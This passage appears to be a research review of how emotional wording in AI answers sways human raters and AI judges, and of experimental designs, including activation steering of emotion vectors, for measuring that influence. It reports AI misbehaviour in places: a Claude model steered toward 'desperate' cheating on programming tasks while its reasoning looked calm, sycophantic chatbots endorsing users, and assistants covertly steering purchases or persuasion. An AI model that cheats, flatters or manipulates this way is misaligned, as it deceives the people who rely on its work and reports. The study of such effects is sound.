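Emotional support is a hard case for any test based on approval, because it is supposed to change the user's state. A distressed user who leaves calmer has been well served, unless the chatbot calmed her by agreeing that everyone else was to blame. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure comfort and agreement separately. They had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts, once with no special role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other AI models then rated how much each reply soothed the poster, endorsed the poster's view of the situation, or offered a different one.

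Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend endorsed the writer's view 0.21 standard deviations more than the ordinary version did, and the therapist endorsed it 0.10 standard deviations less. The therapist also offered more alternative views, and the friend slightly fewer.

Helpfulness ratings barely reflected these differences. When 94 members of the public rated replies to 30 of the posts from 0 to 4, they gave the friend 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the ordinary version 2.73. They could tell the roles apart more often than chance, but had trouble spotting endorsement even when the researchers asked them to look for it. By majority vote, they caught only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The trained raters also had difficulty, and agreed with each other much less about endorsement than about soothing.

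A developer who relied on helpfulness ratings alone would therefore have little reason to choose the therapist over the friend. The more soothing replies didn't get clearly better ratings, but this is weak evidence that comfort earns little extra approval, because the raters were members of the public reading replies to a stranger's troubles and had little distress to soothe. The study didn't include ratings from the people who wrote the posts, who might have rated the same replies quite differently.

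## AI judges, whose internal state can be read and set

AI models now give many of the verdicts that developers use to train and rank other models, and some employers use AI judges to screen job applicants. Such a judge reads its instructions and the bakery answer, then writes a score. We can ask whether it has a rater state without assuming that it feels anything. The bakery answer would have to change something inside the judge in a way that affects the score.

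In an AI judge, something like a mood would be an internal pattern that many different texts can produce and that affects many different judgments in a similar way. Counting any internal change would be too broad, because every word of the lease advice alters the model's internal activity, including the words that give good reasons, so all influence would count as influence through the judge's state.

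### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. The researchers chose 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about characters who felt that emotion, or about 205,000 stories in all.

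They then fed the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They subtracted the average across all emotions from each of these averages and removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text. The result was one vector for each emotion, a direction in the space of possible activations.

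The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active at a dose of 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, although the rest of the message was identical and the user expressed no fear.

Steering means adding one of these vectors to the activations while the model runs. To test whether steering affects Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess. Without steering, being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then steered with one vector at a time while the model read half of the activities, and left the other half unsteered.

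The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time after the first change and 15% after the second. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely tracked the correlation between each vector's ordinary activation and Claude's preferences (r = 0.85).

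The vectors also affected how sycophantic Claude was. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the study linked sycophancy to the "loving", "happy" and "calm" vectors, and suppressing such vectors made the model harsher.

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered a smaller open model, Llama 3.1-8B, along two directions, one from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from calm to aroused. On political questions where the user had stated an opinion, the model's answer matched the user's 78% of the time without steering. Raising arousal increased this to 84%, and lowering arousal reduced it to 61%. The same steering had much less effect on philosophical questions, moving the rate from 69% to between 65% and 71%.

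Pleasantness had less consistent effects. Steering towards unpleasantness cut agreement on the political questions to 47%, but on questions about language-processing research, steering in either direction reduced agreement. These results don't fully match those from Claude, where "calm", a low-arousal emotion, was among the vectors linked to sycophancy. A given emotion may therefore not make every model more agreeable.

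### From preferences to grades

Sofroniew and colleagues' preference experiment measured which activities Claude would rather do, whereas a judge scores somebody else's answer. They also steered the model only while it read particular activities, which is more like making one option seem pleasant than putting the judge in a good mood. A good mood would affect how the judge sees both options, so its effect would largely cancel in a comparison.

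An active emotion vector may reflect the text the judge is reading rather than the judge's own state. The same vectors respond to the emotions of fictional characters, users and Claude, tracking whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. The "afraid" vector may be active during the sentence about the empty shop in February only because the sentence is about something frightening. A reading taken just before the judge writes its score would be more informative. In Claude, vector activity at the last token before a reply predicted the emotion in the reply better than activity at the end of the user's message did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59).

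The effect of early wording can last until that point. In another test, a user said their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the difference persisted through the shared description, and the "happy" vector was much more active just before Claude's reply in the good case. This resembles an urgent opening followed by the same lease advice, except that trouble in a marriage is a new fact that Claude ought to respond to.

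Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors may track the model's situation, such as having few options left, rather than the emotions people use to describe it. Steering would then act on a proxy for whatever drives the behaviour. Some of the evidence comes from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Steering it towards negative emotions made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, but so did steering it towards a "perfectionist" personality, which isn't an emotion. If Peiris is right, the "afraid" vector might reflect how risky a lease is, which a judge should take into account.

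How time pressure would affect a model is less obvious, because a countdown clock doesn't leave it less time to read. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) also objects that Claude's emotion vectors change its output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as biological emotions do. Still, a deadline mentioned in a text can affect the vectors. In examples from Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the "desperate" vector spiked when Claude reasoned that only seven minutes remained, and became active when Claude noticed it was using up its token budget.

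Steering with that vector made Claude cheat more on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A judge's explanation of its score might therefore show no sign of such a state.

### Recording a state and holding it fixed

Nobody can observe how a person would score the urgent version while in the state that the plain version would have produced. An experimenter can come much closer with an open model, because the model can process each version with no memory of the other, and the experimenter can record and overwrite its activations.

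For the bakery answers, the judge would first score the plain version while the experimenter recorded the activity of the chosen emotion vectors. It would then score the urgent version, and comparing the two recordings would show whether the wording had changed the state. In a third run, the judge would read the urgent version again while the experimenter reset only the emotional activity to the level recorded for the plain one. If $h$ stands for the activations at a given token and layer, and $u$ is an emotion vector scaled to length 1, the new activations are

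$$h' = h_{\text{urgent}} + \big(u \cdot h_{\text{plain}} - u \cdot h_{\text{urgent}}\big)\,u$$

The urgent version is longer, but the advice after its opening is identical, so the experimenter can match the two texts token by token from there.

Suppose the scores are those of the earlier example, in which the urgent version got 6.4 and the plain one 4.1, and that the third run gives 4.6. *Beyond Scores* (2026), which studies AI judges of summaries, measures how much of an original rating returns when experimenters restore the original activations. Applied here, the measure gives

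$$\frac{4.6 - 6.4}{4.1 - 6.4} \approx 0.78$$

About 78% of the urgent version's advantage would then have come through the recorded state. The remaining 0.5 points would be the direct effect of the wording.

The result would depend on replacing only the emotional part of the activations, because copying all of them from the plain run could also carry over its verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tested 41 AI judges and found that replacing activations first flipped the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the layers. Even a single emotion vector may carry information about the lease, so the experimenter could check by asking the judge about the lease's terms and risks after the replacement. If the judge now overlooked the five-year commitment, the replacement would have removed relevant information as well as the emotion.

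Changing the activations might also affect which words the model writes without affecting its assessment. Sun and colleagues found evidence of this when they steered Llama's refusals of harmful requests. Lowering arousal raised the refusal rate to 90%, but the rate fell to 44% when the researchers froze the scores the model assigned to 21 typical words, such as "can't" and "Here". Steering a judge might likewise only make it more likely to write a high number. An experimenter could test for this by reversing the scale so that 1 is the best score. This explanation is less likely for Claude's preference experiment, because the model chose between the letters A and B.

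Parts of the experiment already seem feasible. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports moving activations from passages with emotional keywords into a model's processing of passages without them. This transferred a general emotional signal, but the emotion the model recognised seemed to depend on the receiving passage. One of the comparisons used only eight pairs. If the finding holds up, it may be easier to reset how emotional a judge's state is than to reset fear or pleasure specifically.

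Telling an AI judge that it is anxious is simpler than steering its internal state, but an external state test that does this might measure how well the judge plays a part. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on choices between a sure payment and a gamble. A model prompted to feel even mild fear never gambled, and in its reasoning it treated fear as something the user wanted it to show. Steering with a fear vector made the model more cautious while leaving it sensitive to the payoffs, but the effects were smaller and less reliable.

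### The closest experiment so far

A published run of the full experiment on emotional wording is hard to find. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They changed the framing, but not the facts, of answers to 4,500 questions, for example by adding a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Seven AI judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. In three of the judges, all open models, the researchers recorded the activations and estimated the direction in which each kind of framing shifted them.

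Adding such a direction while the judge read an unaltered answer reproduced the biased scoring, and subtracting it while the judge read a reframed answer brought the score close to the original. Random changes of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. A predictor based on these directions could also identify answers that a judge would mark down because of their framing. Given one such answer and one scored fairly, it would rank them correctly 82% of the time on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with about 63% for a language model that saw only the text.

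Xu and colleagues estimated the directions from cases in which the framing had changed the score by at least two points, so the directions may partly represent a low score itself rather than a state that leads to one. They can't represent only a low score, because using the direction for a different kind of framing had less than half the effect. The researchers claim only that changing the activations in this way is enough to change the score. They say it would take a separate test to find out whether the framing normally works through the same change in activations.

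There was also little effect of tone to trace. In Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting answers in a more negative tone lowered scores by only 0.07 points on average, whereas the note about dissatisfied reviewers lowered them by 1.56. Across all seven judges, unfavourable framing generally lowered scores more than favourable framing raised them. This resembles the penalty people gave a blunt chatbot, but it doesn't mean the judges were annoyed.

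### How judges respond to tone and pressure

Speech allows unusually well-matched comparisons because a speaker can change the emotion without changing the words. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* used 800 recordings in which ten people each read the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices. The table shows how often AI judges and human listeners preferred an emotional recording to the neutral one, counting each tie as half a preference.

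| Voice compared with neutral | AI judges | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 53% | 41% |
| Sad | 40% | 22% |

People and AI judges both marked down sad speech, people more strongly, but on average only the AI judges favoured happy speech. The human figures come from just 15 pairs of each kind. When *Louder, Longer, Livelier* had the judges score recordings one at a time, sad and angry voices often scored below neutral, but Gemini-3.1-pro scored happy and angry ones higher. The judges' explanations rarely named the feature of the sound that had changed their verdict. These results establish a total effect of delivery, but not whether it worked by changing the judges' internal states, which nobody recorded. A lively voice may also reasonably count as better speech.

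Judges of written text seem to reward some kinds of forceful wording more than others. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine AI evaluators score 5,500 AI-written cover letters and estimated which features of the writing predicted the scores. All nine rewarded assertive wording and penalised angry wording. The evaluators that rewarded assertive wording most tended to reward energetic wording least, even though assertive letters also tended to be energetic. By far the strongest predictor was how closely a letter matched the job advertisement.

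A confident, composed letter would do well with these evaluators, while one that said "You have to settle this now" might not. But Pagan and colleagues compared existing letters instead of changing one letter's tone, so the assertive letters may also have made better points. Every letter was also highly positive, so the comparison reveals little about the effect of cheerfulness. When the evaluators also saw the applicant's CV, they had weaker preferences between the models that had written the letters, and the most favoured model's advantage fell from 0.45 points to 0.12 on a 10-point scale. Giving a judge more facts may therefore reduce the influence of style, however that influence works.

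In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) asked whether stronger wording makes a model more ready to concede when the wording adds no information about the right answer. Seven models answered questions, and a simulated user then pushed each model to change its answer, using corrections that were sometimes valid and sometimes false. Four people had rated how much pressure each of the user's messages applied. The researchers used signal detection theory to separate a model's readiness to concede from its ability to tell valid corrections from false ones.

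Stronger wording clearly made only one of the seven models, Ministral 14B, more likely to concede. Each additional point of rated pressure raised its odds of conceding by about 30%, roughly halved the odds for two versions of GPT-6, and had no clear effect on the other four. When the user pushed several times with increasing force, models were nearly always most likely to give in at the first push. Citing a source that the model couldn't check had more effect than forceful wording. It made five models more likely to concede than plain disagreement did, and made four worse at telling valid corrections from false ones.

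These models were defending their own answers, which a judge does not do. The stronger messages also varied more in forcefulness or claimed expertise than in emotion. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that urgent wording generally makes current models lenient.

Basta and colleagues also tried telling models to change an answer only if the change survived re-examination. This made GPT-6 Luna more reluctant to concede, both when the user was right and when the user was wrong, but no better at telling the two cases apart. Warning an AI judge about urgent wording might similarly make it stricter without making it more accurate.

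Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that appeals placed in the graded work slightly raised the scores that models of the time gave to wrong maths solutions. Flattery and pity were among the weaker appeals.

### Standing in for human raters

AI judges would be a cheap and convenient substitute for people in testing emotional wording, but they can agree with people on average even when their emotional associations differ. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared three models that were among the most advanced in June 2025 with more than 500 people. The models rated the beauty of 347 images and reported associated emotions and bodily sensations. Their average beauty ratings were closer to the human average than a typical individual's ratings were, although the models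 rated images about 1.3 points higher on a 9-point scale.

Joy and satisfaction were positively associated with beauty for both people and models, and disgust was negatively associated with it. But awe and entrancement were positively associated with beauty only for the models. People associated beauty with sensations in the upper abdomen, and most of the model runs didn't. Abe and colleagues studied reported associations, and a model that reports a sensation in its abdomen is presumably reproducing what people write about theirs. So even if an AI judge gives the bakery answers the same average scores as human raters, emotional wording may affect its scores differently.

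This could mislead a developer. In the speech experiment, the AI judges would have recommended a happy voice over a neutral one, but the listeners preferred neutral. An AI judge reads "You plainly have a head for business" as a compliment to somebody else, so its score is weak evidence of how the owner would react. If urgency affects people mainly by making them check less, a judge that reads every clause regardless of the deadline would miss the effect.

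When a developer trains a model on an AI judge's verdicts, training rewards any wording that raises the judge's scores, whether or not the judge resembles a person. An experiment on the judge's activations could help explain why a wording raises the scores. When the verdicts come from people, the same experiment can at most suggest which wordings to test on them.

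## Experimental designs that can detect influence through the rater's state

An external state test varies the state raters start in, so it can miss a state that the answer itself creates. Six other designs come closer to detecting that kind of influence. The weaker ones establish only that wording matters, while the stronger ones estimate how much of its effect passes through the rater's state. All six need raters, because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk concede, studying a model's outputs can't show that rater state caused a pattern in them. Showing that would take data on the raters or a controlled rating experiment. Researchers have run parts of most of these designs on AI outputs, but apparently nobody has run a complete one with human raters.

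The bakery figures are again illustrative, with 200 raters in each group and a standard deviation of 1.2 points in the scores. The difference between two group averages therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 1.2^2/200} = 0.12$.

### Scoring the claims alone

A person or an AI model reduces the answer to its claims and reasons. In the bakery example, these are the rent, the five-year term, the guarantee, the Friday deadline and the suggestion to ask for a right to leave. A second rater scores that list without seeing the answer, and the experimenter compares this score with the score for the full answer.

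The gap between an answer's score and the score of its claims listed alone reflects everything else in the answer, including clear writing and warmth as well as any change in the rater's mood. There's little reason to measure this gap if matched versions of the answer exist, because both reduce to the same list and comparing them directly gives the effect of the wording. But a developer could measure it for thousands of ordinary answers that nobody has rewritten, then select those whose scores drop most for a stronger test.

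The comparison assumes that the list keeps everything that deserves credit. This is roughly true for lease advice but clearly not for a kind reply to someone who is grieving. The list may also include the urgency, if the extractor records "the decision can't wait" as a claim. That can help, because a rater who sees the claim next to the Friday deadline is in a good position to notice that it is false.

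Two experiments with AI judges come close to this design. In *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a judge compared 480 AI-written data analyses with correct interpretations that the writing model had never seen. It recorded changes to factual claims separately from changes to tone alone. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a second model gave the judge a description of a research idea's style and instructions such as not to reward rhetorical elaboration. Both judges also read the original wording, which could still influence them.

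### Matched versions in different outside states

The next design adds a second version of the answer to the external state test. Four groups of raters read either the urgent or the plain answer, with or without a countdown clock. Comparing the groups gives the total effect of the wording with and without the clock, and shows whether outside pressure changes that effect.

Such a change is evidence about rater state only if the clock alters the difference in pressure between the two groups of readers and affects their scores in no other way. The design can therefore detect wording that raises everyone to the same high pressure, but not wording that adds the same amount of pressure for everyone. It also can't rule out that hurried raters prefer different prose.

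Researchers have varied outside pressure and the wording of AI outputs in separate studies. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI advice in pathology, participants' average reliance on the advice was 0.55 under time pressure and 0.49 without it, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people worse at judging when to follow AI advice. Neither study varied the advice's wording. Cheng and colleagues rewrote replies in a friend's voice but didn't vary outside pressure.

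AI models make it easy to produce matched versions of an answer. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) includes instructions for a model to rewrite an answer in a given emotional tone while keeping its content, length and conclusion. Holding length fixed is useful because length strongly affects votes. The model might still alter a claim, but a check like the one in *Reporting Under Pressure* could catch that.

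An experiment on flattery may need more than two versions of each answer. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Trust rose from critical replies to neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell once the replies became sycophantic. The replies varied in how much they agreed with people, and praise may not follow the same curve. If it does, an experiment that compares only a plain answer with an effusive one could find no effect even though a mild compliment raises trust.

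Adding another version of an answer can help separate raters' taste for warm prose from the effect of flattery on their mood. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* recommends adding and removing features of a treatment that should affect some mediators and not others. For example, one answer to a bakery owner might tell her that she plainly has a head for business, while another says the same of her landlord. Both answers are warm, but only the first compliments the reader. If raters merely enjoy warm prose, both compliments should raise ratings by about the same amount. The match is imperfect because saying that the landlord is good at business also gives the owner a reason to read the lease carefully.

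The same text can get different verdicts depending on how it is displayed. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. When a model had already answered the same request, the site chose at random whether to generate a new answer, which appeared gradually, or show a stored one all at once. Across 265 stored texts, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were more likely to call the instant copy superficial or incorrect.

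Text that appears gradually may absorb readers, or it may look as if more work went into it, and the votes don't show which. An experimenter should therefore deliver both matched versions in the same way. Asking raters to explain their choices can also mislead, since these voters gave substantive reasons for a difference that was unrelated to substance.

### Measuring the state before the verdict

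The experimenter can also record how hurried, pleased or alarmed each rater feels after reading one of the matched versions and before scoring it. This shows whether the wording changed the rater's state, which few of the chatbot experiments checked. Estimating how much that state affected the score requires assuming that the raters who felt hurried were otherwise like those who didn't.

The simplest way to measure a rater's state is to ask her how she feels. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, argue that such a question can also change how participants feel or respond. It may reveal what the experimenters are looking for. It may also weaken a feeling, since people can feel less aggressive after expressing their dislike on a rating scale. Or it may strengthen the feeling by turning vague annoyance into definite anger. In one set of studies they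 cite, the ease of recalling something affected people's judgments only if the experimenters had first asked them to rate that ease.

Reporting that she feels hurried might prompt a rater to slow down and reread the lease. Researchers would then conclude that urgent wording creates pressure but that the pressure doesn't affect the score, even though it would have affected the score considerably in an ordinary rating session.

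Asking raters about their state after they give a score avoids this, but the score can then influence what they report. People forget what they felt, or infer it from what they did. A rater who gave the urgent answer a 6 may conclude that it can't have rushed her.

Hauser and colleagues recommend running the experiment both with and without the question. This precaution is rare. Of 204 psychology papers from 2015 and early 2016 that used such a check, 180 used a verbal one that always came at the same point. It is also less reassuring than it sounds. The quantity of interest is the change in the urgent version's advantage, which is a difference between two differences and has a standard error of

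$$\sqrt{4 \times 1.2^2/200} \approx 0.17$$

Even if the experiment found no change, the question might still have added or removed about 0.33 points. That is more than a third of the advantage of an urgent version that gains 0.9 points.

They prefer a pilot study, in which one group reads the answers and reports its feelings. The main experiment doesn't ask about feelings, so the question can't disturb the raters whose scores count. But nobody gives both a feeling and a score, which leaves two separate links that may not add up to an effect in the expected direction.

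Continuous recordings interrupt people less. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements and skin conductance of 24 people as they judged pairs of AI answers, rating each answer in turn and then choosing between them. Participants read the answers they preferred differently from the ones they rejected. The experimenters didn't vary emotional wording, and people may read an answer differently because they already like it. But the same equipment would work with matched versions of an answer that differ only in emotional wording.

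Recordings of this kind could also be used to increase influence instead of detecting it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) examines conversations in which a language model adapts its persuasion to a person's physiological signals without telling them. Using such signals in training would help a model find the wording that moves people most.

Hauser and colleagues point out that many behaviours don't correspond to a single feeling. Physiological signals are ambiguous too, since a racing pulse could mean alarm, delight or irritation. Sometimes a reaction doesn't show up in behaviour at all. Naveed and Fain's participants thought the accuracy-first chatbot was less respectful than the ordinary one, yet they exchanged slightly more messages with it (3.57 per discussion against 3.38).

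To detect the effects of urgency, recording what raters check may be more useful than recording what they feel. For example, if raters are scoring advice about a lease and can open its clauses through a link, the experimenter can log which clauses each rater opens before scoring. If raters who see the urgent version open fewer clauses, they are checking less, whether or not they feel hurried. Speed is a poorer measure of how well raters evaluate advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, people who stood to lose money took 40% longer over their first decision and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice, but still used the advice less well.

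Wording that changes the rater's state very reliably can make the effect of that state hard to estimate. Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, simulated experiments in which the measured state was the mediator. When the manipulation worked well and the measure was accurate, the estimates became unstable, because the measured state was almost the same variable as the group a person was in. Suppose every reader of the urgent answer has a pressure level of 8 and every reader of the plain one has a level of 2. Pressure doesn't vary within either group, so the data can't show whether the wording or the pressure raised the scores they gave.

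Maric, Wiers and Prins (2012), in *Ten Ways to Improve the Use of Statistical Mediation Analysis*, suggest also measuring something the treatment should not affect, which for urgent wording might be sadness. If the analysis attributes as much of the score to sadness as to feeling hurried, both ratings probably reflect a general reaction to the answer.

### A standard item after the answer

A carry-over probe tests for a change in the rater without asking about feelings. After reading either the urgent or the plain version of the bakery answer, every rater scores the same unrelated text, such as a plain explanation of how to descale a kettle. A taste for urgent prose can't directly affect that score, because the kettle answer isn't urgent. If raters score the kettle answer higher after the urgent bakery answer than after the plain one, the urgent answer has changed something about them that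 outlasts the reading.

Suppose the kettle answer averages 4.0 after the plain version and 4.3 after the urgent one, and the difference has a standard error of 0.12. The 95% confidence interval then runs from 0.06 to 0.54. That would be fairly good evidence of an effect, but an experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 0.3 only about 70% of the time.

The 0.3 isn't an estimate of the influence on the bakery answer's own score. That influence could be much larger, because people who know what caused a strong emotion often discount it when they judge something unrelated. It could also have the opposite sign, if the rater blames the answer for the hurry.

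The probe works only if nothing except the rater's state carries over from the bakery answer. A rater who has just given a 6 may give another high number out of habit. The experimenter can prevent this by having raters read the bakery answer without scoring it. Contrast is harder to remove, since a calm explanation might look especially good after an alarming one. Replacing the kettle answer with something very different, such as a photograph, would reduce the contrast but might also weaken any carry-over of the rater's state.

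If hurry makes raters careless but not more generous, the average score won't show it. To detect the carelessness, the experimenter could add a second kettle answer with a planted mistake. If 30% of raters miss the mistake after the plain version and 40% miss it after the urgent one, the difference of 10 percentage points has a standard error of a little under 5 points.

The probe is probably better at detecting the effects of mood than of urgency. A good mood tends to affect whatever the rater judges next, while urgency about a lease may fade as soon as the rater turns to kettles. A null result would therefore be weak evidence that urgent wording has no effect.

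No published carry-over experiment seems to have tested whether AI answers affect a later verdict. The closely related *How Human is AI?* (2026) examined whether people wrote emotionally different emails to a coworker after praising ChatGPT, blaming it or expressing anger at it. In that study, the emotion came from what people had written to the chatbot rather than from its answers.

Developers whose rating platforms show answers in random order may already have the data for a rough experiment. They can check the logs to see whether an answer scores higher when it comes right after a flattering or alarming one. This would take almost no extra work, but the earlier answers would also differ in other ways, so the comparison couldn't show which feature was responsible.

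### Blocking the state

A blockage design keeps the output's wording the same but tries to prevent the state it induces in the rater. If an urgently worded output loses its ratings advantage when raters are prevented from staying hurried, hurry probably caused that advantage.

Liu, Ma and Sun (2025), in *Why are the Relatively Deprived Reluctant to Improve Themselves?*, used this design on a different question. They suspected that people who feel worse off than their peers make less effort because they no longer believe they can get ahead. In one experiment, they created the feeling by having people imagine a year-end bonus half the size of their colleagues'. Their last experiment, with 780 participants, also manipulated the belief about getting ahead, and the results suggested that this could weaken the effect of feeling deprived.

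For raters, the simplest block is time. Four groups read the urgent or the plain answer and score it either at once or a day later. Each rater scores only once, because someone who had already given a number might just repeat it. Suppose the urgent version's advantage is 0.9 points at once and 0.3 after a day. If the day did nothing except let the feeling pass, then

$$0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$$

points came through the rater's state, and the remaining 0.3 came some other way. The standard error is 0.17, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.93.

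An influence of that size is easy to detect. Training could still amplify an influence of only 0.1 points, but to detect one that small four times out of five, the experiment would need about 4,500 raters in each of the four groups.

Forgetting can also shrink the urgent version's advantage from 0.9 at once to 0.3 the next day. Even if nobody felt hurried and the whole 0.9 came from a taste for brisk prose, raters who had forgotten two thirds of how the answer sounded would show the same drop. One remedy is to run the same test on a feature that shouldn't affect anyone's mood, such as bullet points. If bullet points gain 0.9 at once and 0.7 a day later, forgetting seems to account for 0.2 of the urgent version's 0.6 loss, which leaves 0.4 to attribute to the rater's state. But this estimate combines eight group averages and has a standard error of 0.24, so the 0.4 could easily be chance.

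A delay also gives people time to learn things. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a browser extension prompted eight people to rate their chatbot conversations and then to rate them again, on average 44 hours later. They gave both ratings for 71 conversations. Trust changed in 40 of these, falling in 32. In interviews, participants mostly described trying the advice or checking it elsewhere, although the ratings alone could suggest that a feeling had worn off. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, and a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Something similar may explain why Claude's users gave lower approval to some conversations after acting on them.

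A paid rater judging a response about someone else's lease is unlikely to learn anything new about the lease overnight, so paid raters are better subjects than the bakery owner for testing urgency. They are worse for testing flattery because the compliment isn't for them.

The delay also has to last longer than the state. The department store's compliments persuaded more people after three days than immediately, so for a flattering answer the subtraction could give a negative number even if pleasure accounted for the answer's whole advantage. Alarm may fade faster than the belief it caused, so an owner who has calmed down about February may still think that an empty shop is likely.

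After reading either the urgent or the plain version of an answer, raters could all read the plain version and score that. Everyone would then judge the same text with its wording fresh in mind, so any advantage for the urgent version would come from the first reading. Letting raters reread the version they first saw would also deal with forgetting, but the urgent wording might hurry them again. Scoring the plain version amounts to a carry-over probe on the same subject, and it can't distinguish a lingering mood from a lingering belief that every hour counts.

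### Warning raters about the wording

Another way to block the state's influence is to warn raters, before they score, that the answer's urgent wording may rush them. As with a delay, the difference between scores given with and without the warning measures that influence only if the warning removes it and changes nothing else.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested warning labels on 2,610 people who discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot that always took their side (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026). One group saw no label, a second read only that the chatbot was an AI, and a third read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth group read the same warning as the third, plus a statement that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

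The bare AI label had no detectable effect. The two sycophancy labels lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and the stronger label lowered the rated quality of its replies by 0.14. But people felt just as understood, validated and cared for. They were about as convinced that they had been right in the quarrel, and about as willing to repair it.

The lower quality ratings could mean that people still had a pleasant feeling but discounted it, as they do when someone mentions the weather. They could also mean that people think less of any chatbot with a warning on it. Putting the same labels on a fair-minded chatbot would help separate these explanations, because its ratings should fall as much only if the second is right. Ibrahim and colleagues had no such group. For the same reason, some readers of the plain version of the bakery answers need to see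 the warning.

Warnings sometimes change behaviour. In the first experiment of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), with 1,992 participants, a general warning reduced how far a language model moved people's political attitudes and donations. Overall trust in generative AI didn't fall significantly across the team's experiments. The sycophancy labels showed almost the reverse pattern. Perhaps people find it easier to resist political persuasion than a sympathetic account of their own quarrel. Either way, an experimenter can't assume that a warning blocks the route of influence she wants to test.

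A warning can also make raters overcorrect, as people tend to do when they think a feeling has affected them. If the warning turned the urgent version's advantage of 0.9 into a deficit of 0.2, subtraction would attribute 1.1 points to the rater's state. That is more than the whole advantage, so the overcorrection would be obvious. But if the true influence is 0.3 and warned raters take off 0.6, the scores look reasonable even though the estimate is twice the true influence.

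Telling people about an influence after they have given a verdict may be a weak way to recover the verdict they would otherwise have given. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), AI shopping assistants steered participants towards sponsored books. When participants were then told what the assistants had been doing, the share who kept the sponsored book fell by only about 5 percentage points. This doesn't mean that the rest were still under some emotional influence, as they may have come to want the book.

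### Setting or nudging the state

The parallel design of Imai and colleagues comes closest to measuring the indirect effect itself. It randomly divides the raters between two experiments. In the first, the experimenter randomises only the wording. In the second, she randomises the wording and also sets each rater's state. The first gives the total effect of the wording. The second gives the direct effect, which is the urgent version's advantage among raters in the same state, and subtracting it leaves the indirect effect:

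$$\bar\delta = \big(\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0\big) - \sum_m p_m\big(\bar Y_{1m} - \bar Y_{0m}\big)$$

Here $\bar Y_1$ and $\bar Y_0$ are the average scores of the urgent and plain versions in the first experiment. In the second experiment, $\bar Y_{1m}$ and $\bar Y_{0m}$ are the same averages among raters whose state the experimenter sets to $m$, and $p_m$ is the share of raters in that group.

In a hypothetical example, the urgent version raises everyone's pressure to 8 and also earns 0.5 points for its brisk prose. In the first experiment, it scores 6.4 and the plain version scores 4.1, a total effect of 2.3. In the second, the urgent and plain versions score 4.6 and 4.1 at a pressure of 2, and 6.4 and 5.9 at a pressure of 8. The urgent version leads by 0.5 at both pressures, so the indirect effect is 2.3 − 0.5 = 1.8. With 200 raters in each of the six groups, the standard error would be about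 0.15.

This improves on joining two separate links because the second experiment uses both versions, so it shows how much of the advantage remains when the rater's state is held fixed. But it still requires that a pressure of 8 affects a rater in the same way whether the experimenter or the answer produced it. This condition fails if the experimenter creates pressure with a clock that also shortens her reading time. The formula also requires that, for each rater, a change in state affects the scores of both versions equally.

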